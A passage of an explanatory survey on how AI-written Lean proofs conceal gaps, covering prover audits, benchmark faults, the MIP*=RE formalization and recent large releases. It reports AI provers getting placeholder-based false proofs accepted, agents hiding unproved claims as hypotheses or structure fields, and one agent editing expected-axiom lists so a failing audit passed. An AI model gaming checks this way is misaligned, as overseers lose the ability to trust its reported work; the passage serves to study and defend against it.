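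Vamshi and Yang, who ran all their experiments on Lean 4.15.0, attribute the false proofs to the `apply?` bug that DeepSeek had reported for Lean 4.9.0. They say the bug persists in 4.15.0. This doesn't fit what Lean's developers and users found in 2025. From version 4.13.0 onwards, Lean added faulty theorems like DeepSeek's to the environment and printed the usual `sorry` warning.

The one false proof that Vamshi and Yang print is for problem B5 from the 1997 Putnam competition. Let t(n) be a tower of n twos, so that t(1) = 2, t(2) = 4 and t(3) = 16. The task is to show that t(n) and t(n − 1) leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every n from 2 upwards. The model set up an induction on n, in which almost all the work is in the inductive step. To prove that step, it wrote a series of automatic tactics and wrapped each in `try`, which ignores a failure. The last of them was `apply?`.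 The axiom listing was:

```text
'putnam_1997_b5' depends on axioms:
  [propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

This output differs from that of the original bug, in which `#print axioms` could not find the theorem at all. The original bug also required an undetermined universe level, which this proof seems to lack because it deals only with natural numbers.

Thomas Zhu's second version of the bug still worked on Lean 4.15.0, but it is an unlikely explanation because it used a definition marked `partial`, and the printed file contains only an ordinary recursive definition and a theorem.

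The server's check for `sorry` is a more likely cause. Vamshi and Yang describe it as a scan of the source, which would miss a gap left by `apply?`. Lean would have reported the gap in a warning, but a pipeline that checks only for errors and for `sorry` in the source would ignore that warning.

This explanation is unconfirmed. Vamshi and Yang do not print Lean's messages for the proof, their exact rule for accepting it, or the other false proofs, some of which may work differently. Anyone could settle the question for the printed proof by compiling it on Lean 4.15.0 and reading every message. If the warning appears, the acceptance rule was at fault. If it doesn't, Lean lost the warning in another way that nobody has documented.

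The audited scores do not depend on which messages Lean printed, because a theorem that relies on `sorryAx` is unproved regardless. But the messages do affect the remedy. The fix in Lean 4.13.0 helps only a pipeline that reads warnings, so a laboratory that ignores them could upgrade and still accept the same bad proofs. Vamshi and Yang report confirming the behaviour on Lean 4.15.0, by which they mean that such proofs still depend on `sorryAx`. That dependence is normal for `apply?` and does not show that Lean was still hiding the gap.

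### Why one audit of miniF2F found nothing

By contrast, *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu (ICML machine-learning conference, 2026), found no `sorry` in 635 proofs that developers had already published. These were 438 miniF2F solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. They checked each set against the version of Mathlib that the prover had used. None of the proofs depended on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones and those for trusting its compiler.

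When only Lean's three standard axioms were allowed, all of DeepSeek's proofs still passed, but 11 of Kimina-Prover's failed. All 11 used `native_decide`, which does not leave a goal unproved.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, count one invalid DeepSeek proof for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. Their miniF2F count seems to conflict with the result from Yang and colleagues, since the latter covered both the test and validation sets. The table compares both results with two other checks of miniF2F proofs.

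| Check | Proofs examined | Lean version | Proofs with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GasStationManager's SafeVerify run in 2025 | DeepSeek's 439 original published solutions | 4.9.0 | 1 |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | The case that Lean users had found | 4.9.0 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 438 from DeepSeek and 197 from Kimina-Prover | The version that matched each prover's Mathlib | 0 |
| Vamshi and Yang | New solutions to the test problems from three small provers | 4.15.0 | 0 |

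Yang and colleagues appear to have audited the collection after DeepSeek had removed the only known bad proof. DeepSeek originally published 439 solutions and removed the faulty one in 2025, which would leave the 438 that they examined. The result from Vamshi and Yang also doesn't conflict with the earlier finding, because they used only the test set and the faulty proof was for a validation problem.

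If the faulty proof had still been in the collection, the result on Lean 4.9.0 would have depended on whether the audit counted a missing theorem as a failure, as SafeVerify does.

Yang and colleagues also wanted to audit Goedel-Prover-V2, but the "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements, each followed by `sorry`. The model's paper does not mention this. A script that counted placeholders would have reported a 100% failure rate, even though the files contain no attempted proofs. Without those proofs, nobody can use the release to check Goedel-Prover-V2's published miniF2F score. The 8B model's clean record in the other audit comes from proofs that Vamshi and Yang generated themselves.

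In DeepSeek's published proofs, mismatches between formal and informal statements may be a bigger problem than placeholders. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning flagged 15.2% of the miniF2F test items as misaligned. Yang and colleagues note that this is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate human experts found in a separate study.

### Three known cases and 199 bad axioms

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the bug appeared in "at least three" of DeepSeek's claimed proofs. The three invalid proofs match the cases that Lean users found in May 2025. They do not give a failure rate, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues did not recheck all of the model's output.

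The appendix prints both PutnamBench proofs. The less familiar one is for problem B4 from 2007, which asks how many pairs of real polynomials P and Q satisfy P² + Q² = X²ⁿ + 1 with P of higher degree than Q. The answer is 2ⁿ⁺¹. The model restated this count as an equation between cardinals and used `apply?` to prove it, without any argument about polynomials at that point. The rest of the proof only uses that equation to reach the claimed answer.

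The paper's much larger counts are for benchmark problems, not solutions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems, counting every copy separately. The checkers flagged 4,833 possible faults. For 398 of these, Lean confirmed a defect such as an unprovable or trivially true statement.

Of the 398, the checkers flagged 199 as unsound uses of an axiom or `sorry`, all in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek published with its model. If a problem file declares an unproved axiom, a prover can cite it, and the proof then has a gap that the problem setter introduced. These flagged uses could allow false solutions, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not report how many accepted ProverBench solutions used one of the axioms.

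An ordinary benchmark file that ends several problems with `sorry` also lets a prover cite one unproved statement to prove another. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the command `proof_wanted` instead, which checks that a statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment.

Unlike placeholders in solutions, faulty statements can also make a score too low. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable problems and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

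### Benchmarks that require Comparator

Newer benchmarks can avoid counting false solutions by running a stricter check before awarding a point. *FormalQualBench* is a collection of theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD qualifying exam. Each problem is a small Lean file with one theorem, which ends in `by sorry`, and any definitions it needs.

A successful build doesn't show that any of these problems has been solved, because the unsolved benchmark already builds. The instructions are therefore to check every proof with Comparator, using the original problem as the challenge file and allowing only the three standard axioms.

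An evaluator can use the same setup to measure how misleading the weaker test, a plain build, is. They would run both the build and Comparator on every submission and count those that pass the build but fail Comparator. The FormalQualBench submission described earlier, which joined "ax" and "iom" to declare a hidden axiom, is one example.

Comparator also rejects submissions for reasons other than placeholders, such as an altered statement, so the evaluator would have to sort the rejections by cause to count those due to placeholders. The *FormalQualBench* page explains how to check a proof but gives no totals for agents, so it does not add a rate to those from the audits.

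*Lean Eval* goes further and defines a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark on formalising advanced mathematics, also uses Comparator. Its agents work in a disposable copy of the project. They can read the challenge file and the list of permitted axioms, but the graders take only their proofs and helper lemmas from that copy. The proof file starts with a `sorry` under each target theorem, and the agents must replace them all.

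Under these rules, a proof that contains a placeholder earns no point. But the final score doesn't show how often models submit unfinished work as finished, because hidden gaps and admitted failures both count as unsolved. To show that, the organisers would have to publish the rejected submissions or at least the reasons for rejection.

### How common is the problem?

The 43% and 44% figures are high partly because PutnamBench is hard. With plain sampling and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's 7B model got false proofs accepted for eight of 659 problems, or 1.2%. Those eight were nearly half of its score because it correctly solved only ten problems. On the miniF2F test set, the same model solved about 189 of 244 problems with the same number of attempts. If 1.2% of the 244 problems had false proofs, that would be about three problems, or less than 2% of the model's solutions.

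A prover's false solutions are therefore likely to matter most on the hardest benchmarks, where it has few real ones. A few extra solutions also attract the most attention on these benchmarks.

Published proofs probably understate how often accepted proofs rest on placeholders, because developers choose what to release and other people can then find mistakes and have them removed, as happened with DeepSeek's miniF2F collection. Vamshi and Yang avoided this problem by generating new proofs and checking everything that compiled. But the three provers they used are all small models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about much larger models or agents that can edit several files.

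A wrongly accepted proof does the most damage during training, because the model is rewarded for writing it. Proofs from training are also the hardest to learn about, since outsiders rarely see them. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers did report on wrongly accepted proofs from training, but they gave only one total for placeholders, changed definitions and other tricks.

There is even less evidence from other proof assistants. In the Coq experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, 14 of the 218 miniF2F files that compiled, or about 6%, used `Admitted`. That is much lower than the share for DeepSeek's model on PutnamBench, but the problems were easier and the model was different, so the comparison doesn't show whether Coq or Lean is safer.

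A proof can compile with no `sorry` in its source and still be incomplete, as was the case for up to 44% of one prover's apparent solutions. But provers don't inevitably learn to leave hidden gaps. After the audit, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had more solved PutnamBench problems than DeepSeek's model, and the axiom listing found no hidden gaps in its proofs. Evaluators therefore have to measure the rate for each new prover, which for most Lean proofs takes one extra command and a second compilation.

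## How do large machine-written projects keep track of unfinished parts?

A long project needs placeholders during development but must have none left at release. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how one team managed this. Language-model agents wrote all of the project's Lean code, 126,367 lines in the final library, and completed the main proof in 63 days under human supervision.

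The MIP* = RE theorem concerns what a referee can verify by questioning two provers who cannot communicate but share quantum entanglement. The agents formalised one part of its proof, the analysis of a test that checks whether the provers' answers fit a polynomial of low degree. This analysis shows that provers who usually pass the test must have a strategy close to one based on such a polynomial. An error in the analysis of an earlier test had affected the original proof of MIP* = RE, which was a good reason to check this one by machine.

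### One sorry left

The agents began with a skeleton of definitions and theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A blueprint, a dependency graph linking each claim in the paper to a Lean declaration, recorded whether each declaration was "not ready", "stated" or "fully formalized". Agents then filled the gaps one at a time and treated a task as finished when its theorem compiled.

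By 29 April 2026, only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, but the blueprint listed 114 of its 283 target declarations as not fully formalised. The `sorry` count stayed at one for 335 commits, until 8 May, while the blueprint grew to 672 declarations, 292 of them unfinished.

The two measures disagreed partly because a theorem can lose its `sorry` without gaining a proof. The helper lemma from earlier sections shows how:

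```lean
theorem main_result (helper : 2 + 2 = 5) : 4 = 5 :=
  helper
#print axioms main_result
```

Lean reports that `main_result` does not depend on any axioms. The false claim is now a hypothesis, an assumption in the theorem's statement, so the proof establishes only that if 2 + 2 = 5, then 4 = 5. This implication is true and its proof is complete, so a word search, a strict build, an axiom listing and a kernel replay all find nothing wrong. Comparator would reject the theorem if the challenge file stated 4 = 5 without the hypothesis, but the thousands of intermediate lemmas in a long project rarely have challenge files.

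An unproved claim can also be a field of a structure, which bundles several items under one name. A reader who sees that a theorem assumes such a structure has to look up its definition to find the claim. On 12 April, an early version of the project's main theorem assumed a structure called `MainFormalBridgePackage`, whose only field was the theorem's own conclusion. The proof returned that field and never used the assumption that the provers had passed the test.

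The gap can also be in a definition that leaves out the difficult part. The paper needs an equation between a sum over the edges of a graph and a matrix formula. An early draft defined the sum as the matrix formula, without mentioning the edges, so `rfl` proved the equation. Another lemma was supposed to replace an approximate measurement with an exact one close to it. The draft didn't require the two to be close, and its proof used the 1 × 1 matrix [1] on an unrelated one-dimensional space.

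### Five checks

Lu and colleagues describe five checks, most of which they added after finding a particular kind of gap:

1. A scanner looks for theorems that assume their own conclusion. It splits each statement into hypotheses and conclusion, and flags a hypothesis that shares most of its significant words with the conclusion.
2. A "proof-debt" scanner searches theorems linked to the blueprint for words that agents tended to use in naming unproved assumptions, such as `Bridge`, `Package` and `Residual`.
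3. Maintainers review new helper structures. Before merging one, they require a theorem that constructs it from established facts, a theorem that uses it, or an issue (an entry in the project's task list) that specifies what remains to be proved.
4. An axiom audit runs `collectAxioms` on selected theorems during the build and stops the build if the result differs from an expected list. It contains 68 assertions that a declaration uses only the standard axioms and 228 that a declaration does not depend on `sorryAx`.
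5. A blueprint check confirms that every linked declaration exists. It also searches entries marked as complete for the same warning words and for comments that call a statement unfaithful to the paper.

Only the axiom audit detects placeholders in a theorem's dependencies. The scanner for repeated conclusions is the check for hypotheses like `helper`, but it can miss an assumption worded differently from the conclusion. Agents reviewing the code, not the scanner, found a theorem with three hypotheses about variance that were not in the paper. The repair kept the partial argument as a helper, restored the paper's statement and recorded the missing step as a task, which a later session completed.

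The proof-debt scanner and the structure reviews address claims stored as fields. The scanner relies on names, so it could miss a structure called `Data`. The review rule is also weaker than it looks, because a structure passes if it meets any one of three conditions. Read literally, the rule would have passed `MainFormalBridgePackage` because the main theorem used it.

None of the five reliably catches an empty definition. For example, one function returned the zero polynomial whenever it had no valid polynomial to return. The code compiled, used no extra axioms and contained no warning words, but the zero made a later claim false. Lu and colleagues rely on mathematical review for such cases.

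### The placeholder that led to the axiom audit

The axiom audit was the first of the five checks. On 15 April, the project merged a change that stated the classical soundness theorem, an older result about provers without entanglement, with `sorry` in place of its proof. An automated issue tracker found `sorryAx` among the theorem's indirect dependencies and opened an issue. A commit undid the change the same day.

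On 16 April, another change restated the classical result as a conditional theorem, with the unproved claim as an explicit hypothesis. It also added the axiom audit, which from the start could block a merge.

The repair used the same device as the three-line example, but openly, since anyone who reads the conditional theorem can see what it assumes. A theorem that relies on it must either prove the assumption or repeat it. The final quantum theorem does neither, because its proof does not use the classical result. However, the audit could not have distinguished this legitimate hypothesis from one that an agent had added to avoid a difficult proof.

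### Fourteen minutes with the wrong list

On 20 May, a theorem called `selfImprovement` depended on a helper lemma that still contained `sorry`. The project had already recorded the missing proof as an issue. The axiom audit failed, as it should have. To make it pass, an agent in an automated repair session added `sorry` to two lists of expected axioms, one for `selfImprovement` and one for a related theorem.

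An audit detected the edit fourteen minutes later. The next commit restored both lists and proved the helper lemma, which removed the dependence on `sorryAx`. The change was still on a separate branch and reached the main version later that day with the strict check in place. Lu and colleagues found no other case in which an agent relaxed these lists.

The gap was already known, but anyone who saw that the audit passed would have concluded that `selfImprovement` had a complete proof. An agent told to make a failing test pass can repair the proof or edit the test, and editing a list is much easier than proving a lemma about quantum measurements.

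The expected list must therefore be somewhere the agent cannot change it. The project already protected its review instructions by having the review program load them from the protected main branch, so an agent cannot weaken the criteria for its own submission. But the axiom lists were in an ordinary Lean file that agents could edit. It would be safer to load the audit file from the protected branch too and run it on the agent's compiled code. The script that starts the audit needs the same protection, since an agent could otherwise delete that step. If the agent can't prove the lemma, the check then keeps failing until a person decides what to do.

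In July, the team added a stronger check of the main theorem. They exported its statement, with every definition it needs, to a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and ran Comparator from a separate repository. This protects the statement from later changes in the library, but agents had written the exported definitions, so people still had to read them. The project team and one of the original paper's authors checked them down to Lean's basic notions.

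### How long the disguised gaps lasted

Lu and colleagues traced how long it took someone, or an automated reviewer, to notice several of the early shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Introduced | First noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Edge sum defined as the matrix formula | 27 March | 25 April |
| Measurement replaced by the matrix [1] | 9 April | The same day, but the change merged anyway |
| Assumptions of `selfImprovement` stored in a structure | 9 April | 10 May |
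| Assumptions of `selfImprovement` written out as hypotheses | 18 April | The same day, before the change merged |

The last two rows involve largely the same assumptions. Reviewers noticed them within hours when they were visible in the theorem's statement, but a month passed before anyone filed an issue identifying the structure as a problem. This is only one case, but it supports asking agents to write assumptions out in full.

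The team ran the final version of the proof-debt scanner on 23 old snapshots of the project to see what it would have found earlier. The number of flagged theorems rose to 63 on 6 May and fell to zero on 11 May, the day the scanner entered use. Removing a suspicious name clears the flag whether or not anyone has supplied a proof, so the fall to zero does not mean that agents proved 63 missing results in a day. The team knew this risk and told agents in its repair instructions that renaming things did not solve the problem.

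The rise in the `sorry` count is better evidence that the repairs were real. From 11 May, agents had to restore the paper's exact statement even if this meant putting a `sorry` back, and the count rose from one to a peak of ten during the May repairs. The last `sorry` was closed on 23 May.

A scanner cannot determine whether an added hypothesis is acceptable, as two decisions about the main theorem show. On 8 May, the project rejected a change that would have removed the last `sorry` by adding two unproved hypotheses. On 23 May, it removed the last `sorry` partly by adding the hypothesis that a number k in the theorem is greater than 0.

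The published theorem is false without the condition on k. If the polynomials have degree 0, the paper's conditions allow k = 0, which makes the permitted error 0. If the provers then answer 0 at one point and 1 at another, the theorem would require a constant polynomial to match both answers exactly, which is impossible. Agents recorded suspected errors like this one in 25 notes, and human supervisors decided whether to correct the paper or the Lean code.

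After the scanners became compulsory, only 49 of 4,113 runs up to mid-July failed, and 42 of those failures were timeouts or other technical problems. Lu and colleagues say that proving sessions and reviews had already caught most defects. The project accumulated 21,651 comments and reports, mostly from automated accounts, and a little over half of them concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper.

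### The Riemann Hypothesis release

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. He found it with the company's model Claude. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and that Alpöge acknowledged it uses methods he does not fully understand. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he thinks a printed version would be far too long for any human to check.

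The Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement the next day, endorsed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They certified both the statement and the proof, and said the code's only direct dependency is Mathlib. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

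Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. All the files compiled, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So none of them depends on a `sorry` or a custom axiom.

Sutherland also ran independent checkers. Head Topics reports that nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, accepted every file, although five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of steps. The joint statement says that con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That is a stronger safeguard than using two kernels, which failed to stop the Collatz "disproof" in July.

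It would also be hard to hide an assumption in the main theorem. Its statement is Mathlib's existing definition `RiemannHypothesis`, which has no extra hypotheses or structures and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. An empty definition elsewhere in the 17 million lines would not invalidate the result, because the finished proof still has to establish a statement that Alpöge and Claude did not write.

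An author who writes their own definitions has more room for error. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formal equivalence with the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Michael Rothgang replied within minutes, pointing to a code comment that described the zeta function as a stub, a stand-in for the real definition.

Some checks of Alpöge's proof were still running when the news appeared. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November these included an end-to-end check and a recheck of the full export by Lean's official kernel. The official kernel had already replayed the files one by one, according to unwire.hk, so the remaining checks were retesting results that had already passed other checks.

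The published checks cover the finished proof. The press accounts do not explain how Alpöge and Claude kept track of missing lemmas during about six weeks of work, or whether any unused lemma still contains a placeholder. Such a gap would matter to someone who later wanted to cite that lemma. In Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

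### The Stacks Project release

Since 2005, mathematicians have been writing the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects. In November 2026, Axiom Math, the company behind AXLE, announced that its agents had translated the work's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents had only a loose hierarchy and often found their own tasks. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom Math said they "identified things that they could work on in parallel".

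Much less is public about how anyone checked the result. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* says a proof assistant verified the code, which alone does not rule out a `sorry`. The summary mentions no axiom listing, placeholder count or comparison with trusted statements, and does not say whether Axiom Math used its own `verify_proof` tool.

A single axiom listing would not be enough, because a reference work has no final theorem that depends on everything else. The audit has to cover every result that readers may want to cite. Even a clean axiom list for every theorem would not reveal an unproved claim that the agents left as a hypothesis.

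The definitions are harder to check than those in the Riemann Hypothesis release. Swaminathan described algebraic geometry as a "black hole" in formalised mathematics, which suggests that many of the definitions had no trusted Lean version to compare with. Carina Hong, Axiom Math's chief executive, told TechCrunch, "You want the definitions to not fight with each other." But consistency does not show that the definitions match those in the Stacks Project, because a vacuous definition rarely conflicts with anything.

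Axiom Math could show whether any placeholders remain by publishing the axioms behind every theorem, along with the script that collected them. Checking the statements would take far more work. The MIP* = RE team needed months of automated review and an expert's audit for a proof of about a hundred pages, and the Stacks Project is more than 75 times as long.
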